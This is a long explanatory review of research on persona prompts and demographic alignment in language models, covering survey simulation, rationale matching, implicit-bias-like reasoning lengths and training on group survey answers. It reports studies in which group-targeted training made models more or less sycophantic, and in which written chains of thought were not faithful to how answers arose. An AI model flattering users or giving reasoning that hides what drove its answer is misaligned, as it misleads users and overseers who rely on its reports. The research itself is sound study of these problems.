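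An assistant usually has clues about its user, such as a name, a remark or earlier conversations, rather than an instruction to play a role. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) tested seven models on the same 1,666 questions with six kinds of clue, to see whether users of different ages, genders or ethnicities got different answers. The differences were statistically significant in 20 of 24 comparisons when the user's message stated the attribute, in 9 when the clue was real people's earlier conversations, and in 1 when it was a name in the developer's standing instructions.

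The models apparently do not treat a name or a writing style the same way as the label it suggests. They recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated the age. On two tasks, the difference between Black and White users reversed between explicit labels and conversation histories. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also tested dialect and wrote its names and labels as notes in an assistant's memory. Weeber and colleagues therefore warn that a test that relies on explicit labels can overstate how much an assistant adapts to real users.

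### Adding the group's real answers

In 2024, Meister and colleagues compared a prompt that gave only a group's label with one that also showed how the group had answered the five most similar questions. The examples improved the match to the group's answers for human volunteers doing the same task and for every model except GPT-3.5.

The examples also reduced stereotyping. The researchers asked 346 people how likely they were to read various books, and then had models answer as Democrats or Republicans. Given only the party label, the models exaggerated Democrats' interest in reading. Simulated Democrats answered "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats, and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33%. Adding real answers to the prompt greatly reduced the gap.

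*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* likewise found that personas built from a group's past survey answers predicted new answers better when they drew on more past questions. But this makes the method more expensive, because somebody has to have surveyed the group on similar questions.

### Stating percentages and giving answers

How a developer reads off a model's answer can matter as much as the prompt. Meister and colleagues told models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" were far from the coin's stated odds. The models came much closer when they wrote a sequence of 30 flips or gave the percentages.

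The method also changed how well GPT-4 appeared to match a group's opinions. On the same measure of mismatch as before, a guess that ignores the group and spreads answers evenly over the options scores 0.36. GPT-4 did much worse than that when the researchers read its probabilities directly (0.55), but clearly better when it wrote out 30 answers (0.28) or stated the percentages (0.23).

Writing out answers instead of stating percentages increased the error by 9% for GPT-3.5 and by 44% for Claude 3 Opus. Meister and colleagues call this difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Part of the gap is sampling noise, since even 30 answers drawn from the true percentages would differ from them by 0.115 on average.

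Later work still finds the gap. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether unrepresentative personas could explain it by drawing 100 real Pew respondents for each question and having GPT-4o answer once with each person's attributes. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when they simulated individuals. Models designed to imitate human behavior tended to show the opposite pattern. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating individuals and last at stating percentages.

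Base models need a different prompt from post-trained models because they continue text and don't reliably follow instructions. Grief-Albert and colleagues prompted the base models with a dialogue between an interviewer and a participant, and instructed the post-trained versions to simulate the participant. Their comparison therefore changes the prompt's wording as well as the model.

### Knowledge or association

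If a prompt describes someone only as a "71-year-old Baptist woman", the model has to rely on its training for what Baptists think of assisted dying. Adding examples of the group's real answers can give the model information that its training didn't.

A group label in a prompt may call up accurate information, a loose association or very little. The gap between stating a group's opinions and answering as one of its members suggests that models often contain information they don't use when they play a role. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) looked for such information inside Mistral 7B, using 169 groups defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus. In some parts of the model, groups with similar real opinions also had similar internal representations. The correlation reached 0.63 for some pairs of attributes, such as education and income, but was much weaker for race and religion.

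Little of this stored knowledge affected the answers. When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt with another, the predicted answers moved by less than 2% of their error, and not consistently toward the new group's real answers. The knowledge was also coarse. Predictions read from one part of the model were 21–31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers, but they captured almost none of how the groups ranked on individual questions. These results come mainly from one small model, so they show that a model can contain knowledge about a group without using it in its answers, but not how often this happens.

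In other cases a label changes the answers a lot, but not in a useful direction, as with the female profile that raised offensiveness ratings. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* compared simulated citizens with a real survey. In 110 comparisons where one demographic group in the survey favored a position more than another, the simulated citizens matched the direction in 49 and reversed it in 51. Among the 39 comparisons where the real difference was over 5 points, they matched 14 and reversed 19. Models in the earlier European study, which estimated percentages instead of playing individuals, usually got the direction right. The two studies used different surveys and models, but the contrast is consistent with models being better at stating a group's views than at answering as its members.

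This also helps explain why results vary so much. Models differ in what they learned about a group, and instruction tuning changes how they respond to a label. The prompt's wording affects which associations the label brings up and whether the model treats the label as a request to adapt. A profile can also help by accident, by correcting a general error such as rating all emails as too impolite. This improvement depends on the original error, so it may disappear with a different model.

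### What to expect from a prompt alone

A developer can expect a persona prompt to change many models' answers, but can't know in advance whether it will move them closer to the group's. Williams and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how to find the best wording, so they used one fixed template. Developers should test several wordings, along with a version that has no profile, against real answers. They should do this separately for each group, because gains for one can hide losses for another. In work on hate speech, Yang and colleagues found that better labels don't necessarily come with better reasons.

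Kamruzzaman and colleagues recommend leaving the profile out of labeling tasks when there are no real answers to test against, although this keeps the model's default bias.

Asking a model for percentages is usually a better way to estimate a group's opinions than asking it to play the group's members. Including a few real answers to similar questions in the prompt should also help. Without them, the model's estimates are roughly as good as a reasonably informed stranger's guesses. When Meister and colleagues had crowd workers estimate how groups would answer, their average error was 0.25, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4. Even Claude Fable 5.2's unaided estimates, described earlier, were only about as accurate as a small poll.

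## Checking whether the reasoning changed or only the answer

Two Baptists in Alabama may both oppose assisted dying, one because she believes only God should end a life, and the other because he fears hospitals would pressure poor patients into it. They would give the same answer on a survey, but would probably disagree about whether stricter safeguards could make the practice acceptable. A model that gives the same answer might be relying on either reason, or only on an association between Baptists and that answer.

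People often agree for different reasons, even on questions with little at stake. In natural language inference, a common language-processing task, annotators read two statements and judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators gave very different explanations for the same label on about 13% of items.

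In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted such explanations into eight kinds, including pointing out that a text doesn't mention something and drawing on general knowledge. They compared four annotators in each of two datasets. When all four chose the same label, any two of them gave the same kind of reason 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. After correction for chance, a shared reason predicted a shared label better than a shared label predicted a shared reason. If the same is true of opinions, a model that matches a group's reasons should also match many of its answers, but matching the answers is much weaker evidence that the model matches the reasons.

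### Ways to compare reasons

The simplest test compares rationales, the words in a text that a person or model marks as the reason for a judgment. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected rationales from 744 people in six groups (younger and older Black, Latino and White annotators). Each person judged about ten review sentences or answered about ten commonsense questions, and marked the words that supported each answer.

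The usual score is called token-F1. Precision, P, is the share of the model's marked words that the person also marked. Recall, R, is the share of the person's marked words that the model also marked. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

One commonsense question is where you would find people standing in a line outside, with "bus depot" among the options. Suppose a person and a model both choose it. The person marks "people", "standing", "line" and "outside", while the model marks only "line" and "outside". Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the score is 0.67.

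People who choose different answers will naturally mark different words, so Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only where all six groups had chosen the same answer. They also fine-tuned 16 older language models on the tasks. A model that matched a group's labels well did not necessarily match its rationales well. Larger models were better at labeling, but in most comparisons their rationales were further from people's.

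Marked words are a crude record of a reason, though. Both Baptists might mark "doctors" and "die" even if their reasons differ. A high score also shows only that a model's rationale is plausible (people would accept it as a reason), not that it is faithful (those words influenced the answer).

A chain of thought contains much more information. It could show whether an answer rests on a religious objection or a fear of hospitals, and a developer could compare it with explanations from real members of the group. But it may not be faithful either. Quanta Magazine described research in which cutting out half of a model's written reasoning barely hurt its performance. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, warned that such text "may not be linked to the final output". A 2026 position paper from Subbarao Kambhampati's research group urged researchers to stop describing these texts as thinking. The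 cutting experiment shows that much of the text is unnecessary, but not that all of it is.

Evidence from inside a model doesn't depend on the model's own explanation of its answer. Researchers can estimate which words influenced an answer by tracking the model's attention or by tracing the answer back through the model's layers. Jakobsen and colleagues used both methods, but earlier work had found that the two often identify different words. Researchers can also look for a representation of the group inside the model, but Robbani's work on Mistral 7B showed that a model can contain knowledge about a group and hardly use it. All these methods require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers rarely have for the leading proprietary models.

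Researchers can also ignore the stated reasons and change the circumstances instead. If stricter safeguards would change one Baptist's mind but not the other's, a model that reproduces their reasoning should change its answer only for the first. This test is expensive because someone has to run the experiment on real people first.

### Better labels without better reasons

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of what persona prompts do to rationales, using GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B on 500 social media posts. Three annotators had labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and had marked the words behind any label other than normal. The prompt told the model to take the role of a person with one given attribute, think aloud in character, and then give a label and list the words behind it. The 21 personas covered age, gender, education, race, religion, politics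 and loneliness.

Compared with a prompt that had no persona, 11 of the 21 personas significantly improved Mistral's labels, while 16 significantly worsened Qwen's. GPT-OSS's labels changed least. No persona significantly improved any model's rationales, and several made them significantly worse.

Mistral's better labels probably don't come from representing anyone's perspective more accurately. All three models tended to over-flag with every persona, rating posts as more severe than the annotators did. GPT-OSS, for example, called more than half of the merely offensive posts hate speech under almost every persona. Labels were generally best with the personas that led to less over-flagging.

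Posts that target no particular group make this clearer, because most of them are normal, so a model that mislabels them is almost always over-flagging. On a scale where normal, offensive and hate speech are consecutive steps, Mistral's average error on these posts fell from 0.97 steps without a persona to 0.71 with the persona of someone who is not lonely.

For Mistral, the same three personas (atheist, White and not lonely) did best on posts about race, on posts about religion and on all posts together. If personas gave a model insight into particular groups, different personas should help with different posts. The dataset also doesn't record who the annotators were, so a better score with an atheist persona can't show that the model judged posts as atheists do.

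Yang and colleagues also measured how much personas agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. They compared personas that differed in one attribute, such as the three age groups. On labels, GPT-OSS scored between 0.81 and 0.86. Mistral scored at least 0.83 on every attribute except political views, where it scored 0.57. Qwen's personas agreed less, at 0.52 to 0.66.

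The persona's politics had a large effect on Mistral's labels. The left-wing persona labeled 53% of the posts as hate speech, the right-wing persona 32% and the centrist persona 24%, compared with 25% for the annotators. Yet these personas' rationales had an alpha of 0.75, not far below the alphas for other attributes. The two alphas aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that changing the persona's politics changed the label more than the words cited to support it.

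High agreement between personas may be accurate, because real men and women might also agree about most of these posts. Without annotations from each group, nobody can tell whether the personas differ too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

### One post, four personas

Yang and colleagues give an example of GPT-OSS judging a post that marvels at how white South Africans "still manage to look corporate in their swimming costumes". The annotators' majority label was hate speech. The model's reasoning differed with the persona:

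| Persona | Label | Words the reasoning picked out | How it described the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal education | Offensive | "white", "south africans", "corporate", "swimming costumes" | Making fun of a race and a nationality |
| Higher education | Hate speech | "white", "south africans" | A demeaning stereotype of a protected group |
| Left-wing | Offensive | "white", "corporate", "swimming costumes" | A possible microaggression, perhaps about class privilege |
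| Right-wing | Normal | "white", perhaps "corporate" | Mild teasing, not clearly derogatory |

The four personas sound very different. The one without formal education begins, "I ain't never been to school much", while the one with higher education talks about "social context, power dynamics, and potential harm". But all four pick out much the same words and notice the same mocking remark about a racial group, though they differ in how severe they think it is.

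For the persona without formal education, GPT-OSS first analyzed the post in standard English and chose the label "offensive". It then started speaking in character and reached the same label. It followed the same order for the persona with higher education, but chose "hate speech". In both cases, the model wrote down its choice before the monologue in dialect or academic language, so the monologue can't have produced that choice. The persona may still have influenced the earlier analysis, because the prompt mentioned it from the start.

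Some of the reasons don't come from the persona. In the passages before the monologues, GPT-OSS considered the usual content moderation policies on protected groups. A person with no formal education, or one with a degree, might judge the post without thinking about platform rules.

A single post can't show that the persona caused the difference in labels, because labels can vary by chance. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-OSS judged the same post several times with the same persona, someone without formal education, and called it offensive in one run and hate speech in another. Over all 500 posts, however, some differences were systematic. All three models assigned the three labels in significantly different proportions with the left-wing persona than with the right-wing persona.

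The change in style was more consistent. On a readability scale where higher scores mean easier text, Mistral's reasoning scored 87 for the persona without formal education and 28 for the one with higher education. GPT-OSS's scores were 65 and 53. A developer who judged success by reading a few chains of thought would find the personas convincing, even though their rationales were no closer to human rationales.

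### Whether personas match the groups they name

Yang and colleagues tested personas against real groups using two of the tasks that Jakobsen and colleagues had given their six groups: 500 commonsense questions and 263 sentences from movie reviews. They wrote 12 personas that combined an age of 25 or 45, a gender and an ethnicity, such as "a 25-year-old Caucasian male". They checked whether each persona brought the model's labels and rationales closer to those of the group it described.

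No persona significantly improved the match on either task. For GPT-OSS and Mistral most changes were too small to distinguish from chance, while Qwen got significantly worse in several cases. Its score on movie reviews fell by 9.2 points when it answered as a young Black woman. With or without a persona, the models' rationales were closest to those of older White annotators.

The persona that best fits a group often describes people of a different age or ethnicity. Yang and colleagues report the best persona for each combination of group, model, task and measure. It matched the group's own age and ethnicity in only 7 of the 72 combinations, while choosing personas at random would produce about 12 matches. The personas differed only slightly in fit, so this doesn't show that naming the right group is harmful, but it doesn't suggest that it helps either.

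It is hard to detect an improvement on movie reviews because the models already scored about 95 out of 100 without a persona. Accuracy on the commonsense questions was around 70%, which leaves more room to improve, but those questions don't obviously call for a demographic perspective. The hate-speech posts would be a better test if the data recorded the annotators' demographics.

The human data are also limited. Only one member of each group judged each item, so the rationale attributed to older Latino people on any item is one person's choice. Even a model steered perfectly toward the group would not reproduce that person's choices. Jakobsen and colleagues also excluded many people whose stated ethnicity differed from their recruitment profile, often people recruited as Latino who described themselves as White. The data therefore leave out some of the people who fit the categories least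 neatly.

The models' rationales are lists of words that they wrote on request. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these may not reflect what happened inside the model. A persona could in principle change how a model decides without changing the list, or the reverse. They also ran the tasks without the instruction to think step by step, which changed the average label scores on the hate-speech posts by about two points or less. The labels may therefore have depended little on the requested reasoning, although averages can hide changes on individual posts, and a reasoning model may reason without being asked.

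### Differences that the written reasoning doesn't explain

Psychologists measure response times to study associations that people don't report. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are usually faster when the categories are paired in a familiar way, such as men with careers and women with family, than when the pairing is reversed.

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted this test for AI models. They counted reasoning tokens, the words and word fragments a model generates before its answer, instead of measuring time. In one prompt, they told the model to always sort men under "career" and women under "family", then asked it to sort a name such as Steve. In another, they reversed the rule. The two rules are equally simple, so a model that only followed instructions should need about the same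 amount of reasoning for each.

Lee and Lai ran ten such tests, covering race, gender, age, illness and two pairs of non-human categories, on five models. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B) used significantly more tokens in most tests when the rule went against the familiar association. For o3-mini the average increase was 53%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in the tests of race and gender, where it reasoned longer when the rule followed the stereotype. It also refused 21% of all requests. About 84% of those refusals came when the rule followed the stereotype, whereas about 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against it. Lee and Lai attribute these differences to the companies' safety training, but they did not test that explanation.

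The content of the reasoning did not readily explain its length. Bias came up in most of Claude's reasoning but rarely in that of the other models, which still produced longer reasoning for unfamiliar pairings. A chain of thought can therefore read like a neutral application of a rule even when its length depends on a stereotype that does not appear in the text. This comparison excludes o3-mini because OpenAI did not make its reasoning available.

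Models may, however, spend more effort on any unusual instruction, so extra reasoning need not mean prejudice. All five models also reasoned longer when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Dang et al. (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, found that an internal bias leads reasoning models to overthink complex reasoning tasks in general, and that injecting such a bias changes how much they overthink. A token count can show that a model handles two cases differently, but not which consideration caused the difference.

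*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning reasoning on lowered models' scores on tests of implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings, though the effect varied with the model and the kind of bias. This is compatible with Lee and Lai's result, because a model might need more reasoning to go against an association but still manage to do so when reasoning is turned on.

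The two studies didn't use personas, so they don't show whether a prompt can change these patterns. They do suggest a useful addition to the study of hate speech. Researchers could measure whether a persona changes which posts a model reasons about longest, and compare those posts with the ones real group members take longest to judge.

### Whether models respond to motives as people do

Researchers can avoid the problem of unreliable explanations by changing the circumstances. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, used this approach to study motivated reasoning, in which people process information to reach a conclusion they want. They repeated four political experiments on ten models. The original experiments had 8,558 human participants in total.

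In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 US energy law and learned which parties supported it. Those who expected to justify their party affiliation moved further toward their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion of the law did not change significantly. Other experiments varied how divided the parties were, how strong the arguments were, or whether the text cast political doubt on scientific evidence.

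Pate and colleagues gave the models the same information and instructions. They then measured whether the conditions that raised or lowered people's support had the same effect on the models. They used a correlation that is 1 if the conditions rank in the same order for people and models, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The highest correlation for any model in any experiment was 0.53. Most were below 0.33, and a few were negative.

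The models' opinions were also less closely tied to their own ratings of the arguments than people's were. In the two experiments that asked about argument strength, people's ratings of the arguments correlated with their support for the policy at 0.79 and 0.90. The models' correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. Models often declined to answer, and only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four experiments.

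This is good evidence that models without a persona don't respond to these cues as people do, but it is weaker evidence about group alignment, because the models in the main tests had no party and so no party loyalty for the instructions to trigger. Where the original results were split by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats because most models lean left. In one experiment, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, they added demographic prompts for some models, but the models still did not match people. They also note that earlier researchers found signs of motivated reasoning in models with personas.

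*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that partisan personas made models more polarized in which political messages they endorsed, particularly when the messages used persuasion techniques. But a model could produce that result just by endorsing whatever its assigned party usually supports. To show that it reasons as partisans do, researchers would have to give the model a persona, vary the motive, and check that its answers change when people's answers do, and only then.

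Whether a model should reproduce motivated reasoning depends on its use. A model that stands in for survey respondents should, because otherwise it will mispredict how people react to a campaign. An assistant that dismisses good arguments because the user's party dislikes them would give worse advice.

### Whether a group has a shared way of reasoning

All of these tests assume that a group has characteristic reasons for its answers that a model can match, but the evidence for that is weak. Jakobsen and colleagues found that groups' rationales differed even when they had chosen the same answer. White annotators' rationales were on average more similar to other groups' than young Black annotators' were, especially for review sentences. But each item had only one annotator per group, so the study could not compare people within a group, and some of the apparent group differences may be differences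 between individuals.

Individuals differ in how they reason. In a study by Hong and colleagues, one annotator drew inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16% for the same items. One person's reasons can also change. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes annotators who judged a statement against a text and then against an image. In 157 of 850 pairs of explanations, they kept their label but changed their reason, while in 234 they kept both. These figures probably overstate how often reasons change, because the researchers selected items where the pattern of disagreement changed between text and image.

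*Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) comes closer to the question. It sorted people's reasons for believing or doubting claims into categories and checked whether the reasons varied with demographics. The association was significant for gender (p = 0.009), but not for political party (p = 0.12) or ethnicity (p = 0.47). The analysis was exploratory and could have missed a modest difference between parties. Still, the result gives us grounds not to assume that Democrats and Republicans have different kinds of reasons just because they disagree about so much.

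A better dataset would include explanations from several members of each group for their judgments of the same items. Researchers could then calculate how closely two members of the same group agree on reasons when they give the same answer, and compare this with the agreement between members of different groups. If the averages were 0.55 within groups and 0.54 between them, knowing a person's group would reveal almost nothing about their reasons. The within-group calculation requires at least two people per group. Ten people would provide 45 pairs for each item, minus any pairs who gave different answers.

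Some difference will appear by chance, so researchers should repeat the calculation with random groups of the same size, as Orlikowski and colleagues did for labels. They should also ask some people twice, since no model can be expected to match a person's reasons better than that person does on another day. They should collect explanations as well as marked words, to distinguish people who mark the same words for different reasons.

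If members of a group agree on reasons no more than strangers do, there is no group reasoning for a model to adopt. It would then make sense for the model to match the distribution of reasons within the group, as it would with answers. For Baptists who oppose assisted dying, it would have to estimate how many object on religious grounds and how many fear pressure from hospitals. A model that gave all of them the religious reason would be stereotyping them, even if it got every answer right.

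## Training on a group's survey answers

A prompt doesn't change the model, so the model has to rely on what it already associates with the group. Training can teach it something new, and survey archives are an obvious source of training data because they record both people's answers and their demographics.

### Turning survey answers into training data

People don't talk to assistants in multiple-choice questions, so a developer first has to convert the survey into conversations. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used another AI model, GPT-OSS-120B, to convert the questions in OpinionQA. The model rewrote each question as a message a user might send to a chatbot, raising the topic without giving an opinion. For each answer option, it then wrote replies of two to five sentences that argue for that option. An AI judge threw out replies that hedged or refused.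 This left 1,330 questions, of which the researchers set aside 265 for testing.

They then arranged the replies in pairs for each group. The "chosen" reply argues for the group's majority answer, and the "rejected" reply argues for another option. If most Baptists oppose assisted dying, the chosen reply argues against it and the rejected reply argues for it. For a group whose majority supports it, the same two replies have the opposite labels.

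Zhao and colleagues trained only on questions where the groups they were comparing did not all have the same majority answer. For Democrats and Republicans, 939 of the 1,065 training questions qualified, but only 450 qualified for men and women. They used 30 pairs per question for each group, so the Democratic and Republican models each learned from 28,170 pairs.

In this data, only the answers came from the groups, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote the arguments for an answer option without information about which group would favor it. A model trained this way for Baptists would learn the reasons GPT-OSS-120B gave for opposing assisted dying, whether or not any Baptist holds them.

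### Two training objectives

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen replies. Write m(c) for the probability that the model responds to a message with the chosen reply c. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

−log m(c),

averaged over all the examples. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to write the chosen reply, and it grows as that reply becomes less likely. The rejected replies play no part.

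Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, uses both replies. It also keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training. If m₀ is the frozen copy's probability and r is the rejected reply, the loss is

−log σ( β log [m(c) / m₀(c)] − β log [m(r) / m₀(r)] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each ratio measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began. The loss falls when the chosen reply has gained more than the rejected one, and the pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence. The number β controls how far the model can drift, with higher values keeping it closer to the frozen copy.

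### Thirteen groups and three methods

Zhao and colleagues adapted four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 US groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a prompt separately for each model and group, which produced 156 adapted models. For each test question, they identified the option whose replies had the highest probability under the model and checked whether it was the group's majority answer.

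The most informative questions are those where two groups from the same category, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. The table gives the share of these questions on which a model favored a group's majority answer, depending on whether the model was adapted to that group or to another one:

| Method | Adapted to that group | Adapted to another group |
|---|---|---|
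| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Under DPO, the first column rose and the second fell slightly. Both would have risen if training had only pushed models toward generally popular answers, so the models learned something specific to each group. They still missed the group's majority answer on most of these questions.

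The prompt might have done better with different wording. It gave the model a demographic profile, telling it to keep in mind that the user is, for example, a Republican. It didn't ask the model to answer as a Republican would, and that kind of request moved GPT-5.4's answers further in Wedgwood and colleagues' tests. Zhao and colleagues treat the prompt's result as a lower bound because the prompt gives the model one label, while the other methods use thousands of training pairs.

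DPO improved the match with every group, but by different amounts. Across the test questions, the average match with Democrats rose from 40% to 53% and the match with Republicans from 35% to 42%, so the gap between the parties roughly doubled. Before training, the models matched men slightly better than women, but the match with women rose about three times as much and ended up higher. The match also rose more for people who had never married than for married people. The gaps by education and income widened too, though these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

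Zhao and colleagues decline to call the unequal gains unfair. Each group in a category had the same number of training pairs, and some groups may be harder to match because their answers are further from the model's original answers or because their members agree less with each other. The Republican result fits the first explanation, because models already lean left, but the study didn't test it. Researchers could test it by training models on random groups of respondents that differ in these respects but share no demographic label. Even equal gains wouldn't settle whether the training was fair, because Republicans started further behind and would have stayed further behind.

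### Side effects on questions that name no group

Training on opinions might also change how a model treats its users. Zhao and colleagues suspected that it would make models more sycophantic, since each model learns from replies that its group would presumably like to hear. They looked for this in situations that had nothing to do with the group:

- In 200 Reddit posts, the author asks whether they behaved badly, and other users have decided that they did. An AI judge scored how strongly a model's reply affirmed the author, how fully it accepted the author's account, and how much it avoided a plain verdict.
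- In 1,002 factual questions, the user sometimes hints at a right or wrong answer.
- In another 1,000 questions, the user responds to the model's answer by saying it seems wrong and asking whether the model is sure.

These tests produced seven measures of sycophancy, and the fine-tuned and DPO-trained models took them without any mention of a group.

Under DPO, models trained for Democrats generally affirmed the Reddit authors more than before, and models trained for Republicans affirmed them less, leaving the two about 0.3 points apart on a five-point scale. Although the Democratic models gave more emotional support, they were less inclined to accept the authors' accounts of what had happened. They were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user questioned it. The Democratic version of Llama 3.1 8B did so on 18.5% of questions, compared with 25.3% for the Republican version.

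A single sycophancy score would hide much of this, because increases on some measures cancel decreases on others. Zhao and colleagues put all seven measures on a common scale and found that the average change was about twice as large when they ignored its direction as when they let increases and decreases cancel. In 9 of the 52 DPO models, the average barely changed even though at least one measure shifted by more than a standard deviation.

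Only three measures varied between groups by more than chance would explain: affirmation of the author and the two measures of how models react to being questioned. Each model was trained only once, so some of the variation could come from randomness in training. The four original models often agreed on the direction of a change, which is reassuring but doesn't replace repeated runs.

The training method affected the models' style more than the choice of group did. Supervised fine-tuning made all 52 models trained with it blunter, by more than a point on the five-point scale, probably because the training replies never hedge. DPO kept the models' style much closer to the original. Supervised fine-tuning also made some models easier to mislead. When a user cast doubt on the right answer or suggested a wrong one, OLMo 3 7B lost 11.9 percentage points of accuracy after supervised fine-tuning,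 compared with 4.2 after DPO. For Llama, the loss was slightly smaller after supervised fine-tuning than after DPO.

Some of what looks like sycophancy may be the group's opinions carrying over to new situations. In one Reddit post, a man had left work for five hours while his 92-year-old grandmother was in the hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. The Democratic version of OLMo responded that he was not the bad guy and suggested that the employer might have staffing problems. The Republican version pointed out that most workplaces have policies about time off.

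For both models, the closest training example came from a survey question about whether people had reduced their work hours to balance work and family. Most Democrats answered yes, and most Republicans answered no. The models may have learned a view of work and family from such examples, in which case the Democratic model's reply wasn't just flattery of the post's author. But the example was only loosely similar to the post, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that it caused either reply. The survey question was also about what people had done, and converting it into a training example turned their answers into a position for a chatbot to defend.

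This is the study's best evidence that training a model on survey answers can change more than how it answers surveys. It doesn't show that the change was accurate, because nobody asked real Democrats and Republicans to judge the same posts. Real Republicans might well have sided with the grandson.

### Training on the whole spread of answers

Training only on a group's majority answers discards all the disagreement within the group, and a model that always gives the majority answer exaggerates how much groups differ. Training on everyone's answers keeps the disagreement in the data, but the two objectives handle it very differently.

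In the earlier group, 60% say yes and 40% say no. With supervised fine-tuning on everyone's answers, the average loss is −0.6 log m(yes) − 0.4 log m(no). This loss is lowest when the model says yes 60% of the time, so fine-tuning can in principle reproduce the group's split between yes and no.

With DPO, yes is the preferred reply in 60% of the pairs and no in the other 40%. The average loss is lowest when σ outputs 0.6, which happens when the model's odds of saying yes have grown by a factor of 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the value Zhao and colleagues used, that factor is about 58, so a model that started at even odds would end up saying yes about 98% of the time. Real training usually stops well before this point, and a model can write more than two replies, but training still moves the model toward the majority answer.

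DPO wasn't designed to reproduce a population. For example, Rafailov and colleagues write that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't assert it in half its answers on the subject.

Yao, Cai and colleagues observed this pull in practice in *No Preference Left Behind* (2024). They trained two small, old models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, on synthetic conversations based on survey answers from the US, Pakistan and South Africa. As DPO training went on, the models' preference for replies expressing the most common view grew, while their preference for those expressing the least common view was negative and kept falling.

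Their alternative, group distributional preference optimization, has the model first state a position, such as "somewhat good job", and then write a reply that supports it. One part of the loss compares the model's probability for each position with the share of the group that holds it. The other part is ordinary DPO, except that it compares replies only after the position is fixed. When the model has stated the minority view, a reply that supports that view counts as the better one, so the majority's and minority's preferences no longer conflict in training.

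Yao and colleagues measured the match with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For Pythia and US opinions, the distance was 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.352 after DPO and 0.068 after the new method. The three methods ranked in the same order for Pakistan and South Africa. Most of the improvement came from the first part of the loss, and training on the second part alone barely improved the match.

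A model could match the group's answers almost perfectly while often arguing for something else in its text. When GPT-4o checked the Pythia model's replies on US opinions, only 58% expressed the position that the model had just stated, though this was better than the 47% after supervised fine-tuning. The method also needs a separate model for each group and training data that states people's positions explicitly.

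Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, skipped conversations and trained models to predict survey percentages. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 records of how a particular group answered a particular question. The prompt names the group and lists the options, and the researchers read the model's probability for each option's letter. With p(y) as the group's share for option y and m(y) as the model's probability, the loss is

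Σ p(y) log [p(y) / m(y)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the model matches the group exactly, and it is largest when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose.

They tested the models on questions from OpinionQA that were not in the training data, using the Wasserstein distance described earlier. Here are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Distance from the group's answers |
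|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 |
| Prompt only | 0.173 |
| Training on majority answers | 0.163 |
| Training on the full percentages | 0.106 |
| Another sample of real group members | 0.031 |

Training on majority answers was hardly better than not training. Repeating each answer in the training data as often as people gave it worked almost as well as training on the percentages directly, as expected from the arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning, and resulted in a distance of 0.107. Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, started closer to the groups' answers, and training reduced its distance from 0.138 to 0.094.

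A model could reach scores like these by moving closer to Americans in general, without learning how groups differ. Suh and colleagues checked for this by naming one group in the prompt and comparing the predictions with another group's real answers. For the trained model, the mismatch was larger when the two groups were further apart in education, as it is among real people. The untrained model showed no such pattern. Training also improved predictions for groups missing from the training data, which included only two education levels and no age groups. Santurkar and colleagues had found that models represent the views of people over 65 poorly. For that group, the distance fell from 0.195 to 0.115.

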